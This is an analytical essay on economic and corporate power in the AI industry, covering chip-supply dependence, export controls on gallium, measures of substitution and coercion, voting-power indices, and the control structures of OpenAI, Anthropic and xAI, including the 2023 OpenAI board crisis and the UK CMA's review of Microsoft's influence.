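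Chips are different because a processor that works for one tenant is not available to another. When chips are scarce, a developer is therefore better off with a supplier that few others want to use. In the Colossus lease, SpaceX had idle capacity and needed a tenant large enough to fill a data centre, which put Anthropic in something like the B position. If several developers want the building when the contract ends, SpaceX will have more bargaining power with the same chips. A score with a negative weight would reflect that change, while the other scores could stay the same or move in the wrong direction.

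Even so, a negative weight does not suit a graph of the whole industry. The formula would count all of TSMC's many customers against ASML, as if they were alternatives to it, though none of them can sell TSMC a lithography machine. The formula needs a graph of one product, with ties only between the buyers and sellers who could trade it. Bonacich also warned that his measure ignores differences in what traders have to offer and can mislead unless they are otherwise equal, and AI companies differ greatly in what they offer.

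Betweenness suits cases in which something passes through a firm, such as models sold through a cloud company's platform. It makes less sense on a map that mixes investments, purchases and partnerships, because a path from an investor to a chip maker to a hospital may not carry anything. SpringRank is useful for finding where a shortage could start. None of these scores shows whether a customer could find another supplier. An article in War on the Rocks argues that, in trade between states, what matters is whether goods sit at chokepoints without substitutes, not how much the states trade.

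### States at the hubs

A firm's position can also give power to the government with authority over it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that this power comes from the shape of the whole network, unlike the power that comes from a large market or from dependence between two countries. Newcomers tend to join the hubs that others already use, so a few hubs grow until they are very hard to avoid. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, grew from about 500 member firms in 1977 to some 11,000 connected institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks built it for efficiency, and governments later found that they could use it for coercion.

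Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. It can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, and it can deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To gather information through a network hub or cut other countries off from it, a government needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States needs European cooperation to cut a country's banks off. American agencies can obtain information from the big American internet companies without the consent of US allies, but Farrell and Newman found that the United States lacked the institutions to demand that other countries be cut off from the internet. They use this contrast to show that a state's power over a network depends on more than the size of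 its economy or army.

Ereli's *The Compute Hierarchy* (2026) calls AI computing almost a textbook case of both the chokepoint and panopticon effects. The evidence for the chokepoint effect is strong. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it announced a system that sorted countries into three levels of access, then dropped it in May and began negotiating country by country. The panopticon effect varies along the supply chain. A cloud company can see a good deal about how its customers use its machines, and a developer can read what users send to its models, unless contracts or privacy laws prevent it. Nvidia and TSMC know who orders which chips but normally can't see what the chips compute.

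Cen and colleagues' SpringRank list places the United States at the bottom, as a buyer. The list covers only supply, so it omits the US government's legal authority to stop Nvidia's exports. A map of state power would also need links from each government to the hubs it can command.

The American security think tank CNAS (2023) disputed that supply chains make good weapons, using semiconductors as its example. Farrell and Newman partly share this caution, since they exclude from their argument goods that many suppliers sell without any common infrastructure. That exclusion doesn't cover advanced chips, because few firms can make them or the machines used to produce them. Some American rules also cover chips that foreign companies make abroad with American equipment.

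But the target may have a hub of its own. Washington extended its chip controls to foreign affiliates on 29 September 2025, and ten days later Beijing imposed licensing requirements on rare-earth materials and magnets (Camba 2026, *The Burn and the Choke*). Camba expects the chip controls to outlast China's rare-earth leverage.

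## What others lose if a supplier withdraws

Dependence is what one actor would lose if another withdrew its supply, purchases or permission. A map of suppliers and customers doesn't show how large that loss would be. A chip maker that lost ASML as a supplier could not buy machines as good as ASML's best anywhere else, while a company that rents ordinary servers from one cloud provider can often rent similar ones from another.

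The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), made dependence the basis of power. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants something A controls, and less the easier and cheaper it is to get elsewhere. Emerson left open how these two factors combine, because he thought only evidence could settle it. He also pointed out that such power cannot be observed until A demands something B would rather not do.

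B may also hold something that A wants, so the relation has a second equation, with A and B swapped. Emerson defined A's power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A. Both sides can have power even when this advantage is zero. For example, two firms that could each ruin the other may both have to give way constantly.

The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to countries in 1945. He argued that a large state could steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their reliance on that trade. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) says Hirschman thought a country's dependence was determined by how well it could replace the lost trade, but that he and nearly everyone after him measured the trade itself. His index of trade concentration later became the HHI, which doesn't account for how easily trade can be replaced.

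### The price of losing one supplier

Economists describe ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If one supplier's price rises by 1% compared with another's, buyers cut their purchases from the first by about *s*% compared with the second. A common simplification keeps *s* constant. The cost of a bundle of inputs from several suppliers is then

P = (Σ aₖ × pₖ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

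where pₖ is supplier k's price and aₖ reflects how useful its product is. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. When a supplier with share *w* withdraws, the sum shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its former size, and the cost of the bundle is multiplied by

(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

If a supplier accounts for 20% of a buyer's spending, losing it raises the cost by about 6% when *s* is 5 and by about 56% when *s* is 1.5. One supplier can therefore do roughly ten times as much damage as another with the same market share.

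The table gives the multiplier for several shares and elasticities.

| Supplier's share of spending | s = 6 | s = 5 | s = 1.78 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.19 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 1.50 | 7.9 | 25 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 1.78 | 19 | 100 |

The formula works only when *s* is above 1. As *s* falls towards 1, losing even a tiny supplier becomes ruinous, because the buyer needs something from every supplier. The cost also grows without limit as a supplier's share approaches 100%, so the formula adds little to what the concentration index already shows for a sole supplier such as ASML. It is most useful for suppliers with large shares that are still well short of 100%.

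### A measure of economic coercion

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures a state's power over a foreign company by what the company would lose without access to whatever the state controls. The paper assumes that the company will obey only if obeying costs it less than losing access. That loss is therefore the most the state can demand, whether in money, trade restrictions or political concessions. The paper defines power as the logarithm of the company's profits with access minus the logarithm of its profits without access.

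The full measure lets the target switch between foreign suppliers, fall back on domestic ones and change what it buys. In the simplified version that they calculate for most of their results,

power = 4 × Σ F/(1 − h) × log(1 − R + R × (1 − w)^((h−1)/(s−1)))

The sum has two terms, one for finance and one for all other goods and services. For each sector, *F* is the share of the target's spending that goes to it, *R* is the part of that sector's spending that goes abroad, and *w* is the powerful state's share of that foreign part. *s* is the elasticity between foreign suppliers, taken to be 6 for goods and 1.78 for finance. *h* is the elasticity between foreign and domestic suppliers, assumed to be half of *s*. The 4 comes from an assumption about returns to scale.

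Suppose, using invented shares, that a country devotes 5% of its spending to finance and 95% to everything else, and buys a fifth of each sector's inputs abroad. A coalition that supplies 90% of the country's foreign finance could cut the profits of the country's producers by about 13%. A state that supplies 20% of its other imports could cut them by only 3%, even though the country spends nineteen times as much on that sector.

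If a newcomer takes 10 percentage points of the finance market from the coalition, the coalition's threat shrinks from 13% of profits to 9%, but the newcomer could cut profits by only about 0.5%. Most of the power the coalition loses does not pass to anyone else. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a small alternative at a chokepoint can make a country much more secure without much loss of trade.

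Estimates from 2019 data show that finance is an important source of American power, while nearly all of China's power comes from goods. The contrast is sharper when the United States acts with its allies. Together they often control more than 80 or 90% of a country's foreign financial services. The estimates apply to the medium run, after firms have had time to reorganise. They also lump all goods together, which hides small inputs that China dominates.

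### Cheap inputs that nobody can replace

Gallium is one of those small inputs. Akimitsu argues that a supplier of such a material threatens its customers through shortage and hardly at all through price. For small changes, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price times the input's share of the cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 50% rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.05%. But the manufacturer couldn't make the chip without gallium.

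China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, so its export controls provide a test of what others lose when a supplier withdraws. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. The suspension did not cover sales to American military users, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

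The effect on price was large. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (2026) that gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, while prices inside China held steady. They also mention an estimate that one THAAD missile-defence battery needs about 77 kilograms. Even at the record price, that much gallium costs around $142,000, a trivial part of the battery's cost, so the cost-share argument holds so far.

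The evidence on shortage is more mixed. China's exports of unwrought gallium fell by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by the following spring, despite the suspension. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it had received no permits to ship them to American customers. Another supplier, Neo Performance Materials, said a lack of scrap to recycle was holding back its growth. Yet total American imports of unwrought gallium rose sharply in 2025. Most came from places such as Germany and Japan, which recover the metal from semiconductor waste. Some Chinese sellers also evaded the controls by mislabelling shipments.

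Neither source describes a chip factory that stopped for lack of gallium. The controls forced buyers to search for supplies and held back some firms, but apparently did not cause the halt in production that the argument warns of. A longer or stricter ban still could, because the recycled metal originally came from China, and Powers-Riggs and colleagues did not expect new plants elsewhere to reach full capacity before mid-2027 at best.

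The potential loss is out of proportion to the size of the market, so anyone ranking suppliers by revenue would overlook it. The mining news report *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US* cites a US Geological Survey estimate that a ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in semiconductors. Based on Akimitsu's figure for annual output, a year's world supply of gallium would have sold for less than $0.6 billion at early-2025 prices.

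### When an AI service stops

When a supplier cuts off a company's access to an AI model, the company loses the work that stops while it moves to another supplier, plus any lasting difference in quality or price. Suppose two hypothetical customers each have an AI system that does work worth $10,000 a day, and the best replacement is 95% as good. The first reaches its models through a service like Vercel's, where switching takes one line of code, and is running again after a day. The second has built its software around one model and needs 60 days to rewrite and retest it. Over 90 days, the first loses $54,500 and the second loses $615,000, even though the supplier's sales records could look identical for both.

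Real cut-offs show which of these losses matter. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software that OpenAI was then reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf bought some Claude capacity through other providers, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered a discount on Google's Gemini. The product kept running, but Windsurf's efforts to keep Claude available suggest that its users did not see Gemini as a full replacement. Windsurf regained access in July, after Cognition agreed to buy it.

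Cloud services can be harder to leave because they hold a customer's files and accounts as well as doing its computing. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and petitioned the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. The suspension affected office software more than AI, but a company whose AI agents work inside the same accounts would lose those agents too.

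Accidental outages also show how much customers depend on a supplier. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted thousands of online services for much of a day, including the AI search engine Perplexity. Most customers that had not prepared a backup could only wait, since moving would have taken longer than the repair. An outage like this gives a minimum estimate of dependence, because it shows what customers lose in the first hours, when they expect the service to return, but little about what they would do if it never did.

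The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 came too soon after its launch to show that either. OpenAI asked its staff in a survey how much headcount they would give up to keep their agents. This comes closer to measuring dependence in Emerson's sense, although the respondents worked for the company that makes the agents and did not have to make the trade. Other companies could ask the same question about each outside supplier.

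### Dependence in both directions

A supplier that withdraws also loses a customer. Bhattathiripad and Veetil estimate both losses for trade between countries. They use a model of 80 economies with 50 industries each, cut the trade between one pair at a time and calculate how much economic activity each side loses after firms have found what replacements they can. They assume that 30% of the displaced trade finds no replacement and that prices stay fixed, so the results describe the short run. They then compare the two losses, each as a share of its own economy:

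asymmetry = (loss of A − loss of B) / (loss of A + loss of B)

The score is 0 when both sides lose equally and approaches 1 when A suffers nearly all the loss. In a break between China and the United States, China would lose 1.37% of its activity and the United States 0.56%, which gives China a score of 0.42. In a break between Taiwan and China, Taiwan would lose 7.4% and China 0.6%. In the median pair, one side loses 4.4 times as much as the other, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced.

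Much of this comes from size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a bigger economy. The trade balance explains almost nothing. The United States buys far more from China than it sells there, but still comes out as less dependent.

The same comparison applies to a developer and its cloud supplier. If SpaceX took back Colossus 1, Anthropic would lose about a fifth of its compute, on the end-of-2025 estimates. Treating that as a fifth of its spending on compute, the withdrawal formula gives a rise in its computing costs of 6% if *s* is 5, or 56% if *s* is 1.5. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in rent until it found another tenant. A chip shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to replace the building and easy for SpaceX to find a new tenant quickly, and a glut would do the reverse. The power advantage can therefore shift from one company to the other without any change in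 the contract.

Investment ties complicate the comparison. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, sell its models to their own cloud customers and own stakes in it. If either cut Anthropic off, that company would lose rent and sales commission, and its stake would probably fall in value. Cen and colleagues note that when companies supply and finance one another in loops like this, it is no longer clear who is upstream. One company still depends more on the other, but working out which one means adding up every tie between them, and the terms of many of those ties are confidential.

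### The elasticity is the weak point

Everything above depends on *s*, which people rarely measure. Clayton and colleagues call the trade elasticity "notoriously difficult" to estimate, even with decades of customs data, and nobody has comparable data for AI models or data centres. Errors in *s* matter most when the supplier has the most power. For a supplier with a 20% share, lowering *s* from 5 to 4.8 hardly changes the loss, but lowering it from 1.5 to 1.3 raises the loss from 56% to 110%.

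When Bhattathiripad and Veetil varied their assumptions about replacement, the size of the losses changed a good deal, but the stronger side stayed the same in at least 99% of pairs of countries. It is therefore easier to establish which side depends more than to establish how much more. The stronger side rarely changes partly because they apply the same assumptions to both countries, so many errors cancel. The errors would cancel less between a developer and a cloud company, because replacing a data centre is a different problem from replacing a tenant.

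Buyers also tend to substitute less than forecasters expect. Akimitsu reports a rule of thumb that manufacturers would switch from copper to aluminium once copper cost three times as much. Copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much for most of the past five years, but manufacturers have not switched. Instead, they use less of the expensive material in each product. The AI equivalent would be a company that keeps using an expensive model but sends it fewer or shorter requests.

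Substitution gets even harder in a crisis because everyone attempts it at once. The withdrawal formula holds the remaining suppliers' prices constant and assumes they have room for new customers. Anthropic processed 29.8% of the tokens on Vercel in July 2026. If it had stopped, the other developers there would have needed to process 42% more tokens to absorb all of its work, when chips were already scarce. A single team that leaves Anthropic on an ordinary day doesn't strain the other developers' capacity, so an elasticity estimated from ordinary switching will understate what customers would lose in a withdrawal.

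The loss shrinks over time as substitutes become available. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months on average, which suggests that a customer cut off from the best closed model could before long run something about as good, though its competitors might have a better one by then. Physical inputs take longer to replace. A new mine typically needs a decade or more from discovery to first production. Gallium should be quicker, because Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina, which contains gallium, and need only add equipment to extract it.

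Using the power speeds this up. Emerson expected the weaker side of an unequal relationship to look for other sources or come to want the thing less. Since China's ban, the American government has invested in gallium plants at home and abroad and launched a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals. Clayton and colleagues show that a dominant state can gain by committing to limit its threats, because partners who feel safer will rely on it more. A supplier that has never threatened anyone may therefore have the most dependent customers.

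## Who controls a developer, on paper and in practice

The measures so far treat each developer as a single actor. But a company's chips, customers and bargaining position give power to whoever can decide what the company does. That may be a founder, a board of directors, a group of trustees or an outside investor. The share register is the natural place to start looking, because it lists how many votes each owner can cast.

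### When a vote decides the result

An owner's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three shareholders have 49%, 26% and 25% of a company's votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. No shareholder can pass a proposal alone, but any two can. The holder with 49% therefore has no more influence over the result than the holder with 25%, despite having nearly twice as many votes.

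Voting power indices measure how often a holder's votes decide the result. The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed one in 1965 that counts the coalitions to which a holder is critical, meaning those that win with the holder and lose without it.

Banzhaf index of i = (coalitions to which i is critical) / (the same count, summed over all holders)

In the example, the winning coalitions are the three pairs and the full group. Both members of each pair are critical, but no member of the full group is, because it still wins if any one of them leaves. Each holder is therefore critical twice, out of six times in total, and so has a third of the power.

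The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had published a different index in 1954. To calculate it, you list the holders in every possible order and add their votes one holder at a time. In each order, the pivotal holder is the one whose votes first bring the total above half.

Shapley-Shubik index of i = (orders in which i is pivotal) / (all possible orders)

Three holders can line up in six orders. The second in line is always pivotal, and each holder is second in two of the six orders, so this index also gives each of them one third.

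Small changes in holdings can change the scores drastically:

| Votes held | Shapley-Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 26, 25% | 33, 33, 33% | 33, 33, 33% |
| 50, 26, 24% | 67, 17, 17% | 60, 20, 20% |
| 51, 25, 24% | 100, 0, 0% | 100, 0, 0% |

If the largest holder has exactly half the votes, it can block every proposal but needs another holder's support to pass one. One more percentage point lets it pass proposals alone.

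Many listed companies have one large holder and thousands of small ones. Imagine that one holder has 40% of the votes and that countless tiny holders share the other 60%. The large holder is pivotal if the small holders ahead of it in line have between 10 and 50% of the votes. Its place in the line is random, so the probability is 40/60, and its Shapley-Shubik score is two thirds. For any single holder with a share *w* below half, facing only tiny holders, the score is

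w / (1 − w)

A holder with 20% of the votes scores 25%, and one with 45% scores 82%.

The Banzhaf index gives the same 40% holder nearly all the power. It assumes that each small holder votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, so about half of them support any proposal and the large holder almost always decides the outcome. The Shapley-Shubik index in effect assumes that the small holders' total support could be anything from none to all, as it might if they all reacted to the same news. Real investors often follow the same few advisers, which makes the lower Shapley-Shubik score more believable. But many small investors never vote, and if more than a third of the small holders' votes go unused, the 40% holder has a majority of the votes cast.

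### Control through chains of ownership

An owner can also control a company by controlling one of its shareholders. If a family holds 60% of firm B, and B holds 60% of firm C, the family is entitled to only 36% of C's profits, but it decides how B votes and so controls C too.

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced such chains across the world economy. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and followed the shareholdings in both directions, which gave them a network of about 600,000 firms and shareholders with a million ownership ties. They then calculated how much corporate revenue each holder controlled, directly or through other firms:

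cᵢ = Σ Cᵢⱼ × (vⱼ + cⱼ), over all firms j in which i holds shares

Here vⱼ is the revenue of firm j, cⱼ is the revenue that j controls, and Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of control that i has over j. In one version, a holder with more than half of a firm's shares gets all the control. If B has revenue of $5 billion and C has $10 billion, B controls $10 billion and the family controls $15 billion. When firms own shares in each other, the formula would count the same revenue repeatedly, so the researchers added a correction for these loops.

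"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the value of all transnational corporations. A core of 147 firms, closely tied by shares in one another, held nearly 40%.

The main objection is that about three quarters of the firms in the core were financial companies, which may not control the companies whose shares they hold. A fund manager may hold 5% of thousands of companies on behalf of savers. It votes those shares, but it seldom tells a company what to make or whom to hire, and competing managers don't necessarily vote together. By Dahl's test, a fund manager has power over a company only to the extent that the company would act differently without it. The 40% figure measures how much the 147 firms could control if they acted together. Although it is good evidence that share ownership is concentrated, it is weak evidence that the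 core firms run the world's companies.

The method works better for short chains with a clear majority holder, such as the one from Elon Musk through SpaceX to xAI. It would give the wrong result for Anthropic, in which Amazon and Google own large stakes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that strategic partners like them mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. A calculation based on ownership would give both companies influence at shareholder meetings that they don't have. The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues would not correct the error, because it records who owns a stake but not which votes come with it.

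### Who picks the directors

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so the right to choose directors is usually more important than any other vote. At the three developers that are, or may soon be, open to public investors, this right doesn't follow from the size of an owner's stake.

xAI is the simplest case, because SpaceX owns it outright. SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. investingLive (2026) reports from the company's May 2026 filing that Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which together gave him 85.1% of the votes. Those figures imply that he owned about half of all the shares. A letter from investors that Fortune (2026) describes gave lower numbers, 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. The difference has no effect on his voting power, because either number of votes gives him a score of 100%.

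Musk also has protection that the score doesn't capture. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so he can't be removed without his own vote. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, his Class B shares also elect a majority of the directors for as long as he holds most of that class's votes. He could therefore keep control of the board even if his share of all votes fell below half.

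A power index based on shares would be far off for OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%. If many small holders owned the rest, the Shapley-Shubik index would give the Foundation 24% of the power and Microsoft 26%. But the Foundation has the right to appoint every director, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), so a measure of power over choosing the board should give the Foundation 100% and Microsoft zero.

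This still doesn't settle who controls OpenAI, because it leaves open who controls the Foundation. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the people who can replace the board are mostly its own members. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told her that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had picked the current board himself. If he is right, the Foundation's power to appoint the board has so far confirmed Altman's preferences more than it has limited them.

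### Two special shares at Anthropic

Anthropic split control between two special shares, neither of which entitles its owner to any profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which gives them 50.1% of the general vote, and issuing more ordinary shares can't dilute that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect a majority of the board. Anthropic requires the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors, and the four in office in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

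The founders' voting power is far greater than their stake. Lichtenberg reports that each of them owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven together own roughly 10%, but they can win any general vote if four of them agree. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

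The result of a voting power calculation depends on which vote it covers:

| Decision | Founders' company | Trust | Ordinary shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shareholder resolutions | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Election of the board majority | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Election of the other directors | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers as though they were percentages of the same vote. Averaging them would be just as misleading. The sensible approach is to calculate the index separately for each kind of decision, as Dahl's idea of scope suggests.

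The trust's power is also indirect. According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can affect the Claude models mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Those directors can disagree with each other and with the trustees.

A single vacant board seat can shift control on paper. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the four directors appointed by its trust now made up a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust still had not replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the company's charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

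Being able to break ties gave Dario Amodei the equivalent of two votes out of seven. If the directors had voted independently, his Shapley-Shubik score would have been a third, and each of the other five would have had about 13%. If they had split according to who appointed them, Amodei's side would have won every time. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the empty seat, so it still had the power to control the board but wasn't using it while the seat stayed empty.

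Whether anyone can overrule the trust is harder to establish. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. But loops found no such provision in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

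After Anthropic filed to sell shares later that month, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. This would make the failsafe mostly a check by insiders, rather than by outside investors as its original description suggests. Fried thinks such a provision makes Anthropic's structure workable, because trustees who fear removal will compromise. The same fear could stop them from opposing the company on the questions Anthropic created the trust to address.

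The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors that the trust doesn't choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace those directors only gradually. A forecast of who will control Anthropic in ten years therefore depends partly on how many founders will still be there.

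### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Share registers and charters show who has the right to decide, but it takes a serious dispute to show whether that right is enough. The best-documented dispute at an AI developer took place at OpenAI in November 2023 and lasted five days. At the start of that month, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had six members and full legal authority over the company. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The chronology below comes from *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

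| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and removes him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as directors. Microsoft gets less than an hour's notice. |
| 19 November | Microsoft announces that it has hired Altman to lead a new AI laboratory. |
| 20 November | A large majority of OpenAI's staff threaten to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstates Altman and resigns. |
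| 21 November | Microsoft confirms that it will hire any of them. That evening OpenAI announces Altman's return and a largely new board. |

On paper, each of the six directors had a sixth of the voting power. The dismissal needed four votes, and the board had exactly four directors besides Altman and Brockman. Nobody outside the board had the right to reverse their decision. The staff had no votes, and Microsoft's formal rights mostly protected its investment.

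The staff could, however, leave together. Gioino says that nearly all of the approximately 770 employees threatened to go. Without them, the board would have had legal control of a company that could hardly operate. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, signed the staff's petition.

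Microsoft's share of the credit for the result is harder to determine, but a voting index helps make the uncertainty precise. If the reversal needed both the staff's threat and Microsoft's job offers, each side was critical and had half the power. If the staff could have found other employers just as quickly, they had all the power and Microsoft had none. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had little direct contact with the board, and Altman consulted Microsoft about the new directors without giving it the final say.

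Testimony in 2026 pointed to another weakness in the old board's position. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May, former board members testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino. They had an interest in defending their decision to dismiss him. But if their account is accurate, the board had trouble exercising its legal authority long before the staff revolted, because directors can't supervise a company when they have false information about it.

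The reversal was partial. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until March 2024, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, stayed on the board. The episode therefore shows that the board couldn't make this dismissal last, but not that Altman or the staff could have overruled the board on everything else.

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare it with a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli seller. Unilever overrode them in 2022 and gave the seller permanent rights. In both cases, people with strong formal rights lost when they used them against the wishes of those who supplied the money or the labour.

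Two cases can't establish a general rule, especially since Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind. The third is Anthropic, and no such conflict has yet tested its trust. Anthropic also differs in that its employees hold a special class of shares that can vote on a few protected matters. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Anthropic's staff formally hold some of the power that OpenAI's staff had only because they could quit.

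### How regulators test for control

Competition authorities have to decide when one company controls another, even if it holds few or no voting shares in the other. British law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a *controlling interest*, which usually means a majority of the votes. Next is *de facto control*, the ability to determine the other company's commercial policy. The lowest is *material influence*, the ability to affect that policy, for example by blocking proposals. The Competition and Markets Authority notes that no "bright line" separates the lower two.

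The European Union uses a single test instead of these levels. A company has control if its rights, contracts or any other means allow it to exercise "decisive influence" on a lasting basis. Such influence can include a veto over the budget, the business plan or senior appointments. This test is harder to meet than the British test of material influence. The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

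The CMA opened its own investigation in December 2023 because of Altman's dismissal and return. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the question was whether this had grown into de facto control. The CMA examined three possible sources of such control.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its formal rights were weak. Earlier agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit, but it never did. In December 2023 it gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board, which it gave up in July 2024. Internal documents nevertheless showed that senior managers at the two companies were in regular contact, and that Microsoft sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence.

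Microsoft had more leverage through compute. It had been OpenAI's only supplier for years, and the CMA found that this let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, while the investigation was still under way, the companies loosened the arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over most new capacity, but OpenAI could now build data centres with other partners, mainly for research and training.

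The last source was intellectual property. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, and both companies faced restrictions on how they could sell it. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple and launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers.

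In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not set its policy. The evidence supports this conclusion, since a company under Microsoft's control would probably not have found new investors and suppliers to reduce its reliance on Microsoft. But the decision describes the relationship only after the January changes, so it doesn't rule out that Microsoft had more control a year earlier, when it was still OpenAI's only supplier of compute.

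The decision also covers less than a measure of power should. Too much time had passed for the CMA to review Microsoft's original acquisition of material influence, so only an increase to the next level would have counted. The CMA said its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* quotes the campaign group Foxglove as saying that the government's push for growth had "defanged" the CMA.

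The companies' statements to the CMA show the risk of relying on what they say publicly. OpenAI initially said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. In September 2024 it told the CMA about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used this kind of leverage. The CMA could check these statements against internal documents because it had the legal power to demand them. Even so, it took 15 months to reach a decision, and the published version omits many of the details.

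US Federal Trade Commission staff used compulsory orders to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic for a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The staff listed the investors' rights, which included shares of revenue, consultation rights, some control and exclusivity rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The agreements also required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

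The report draws no conclusion about whether any cloud company controlled a developer. This is partly an advantage for measurement, because a verdict of "no control" can hide a great deal of influence just below the legal threshold. A list of specific rights shows which decisions an investor can affect.

### Signs of control to look for

An outsider without a regulator's powers can still check five things. The table gives the most likely answer for each developer.

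| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can appoint most of the board? | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Musk |
| Who can fund it? | Outside investors and lenders | Customers and investors | SpaceX |
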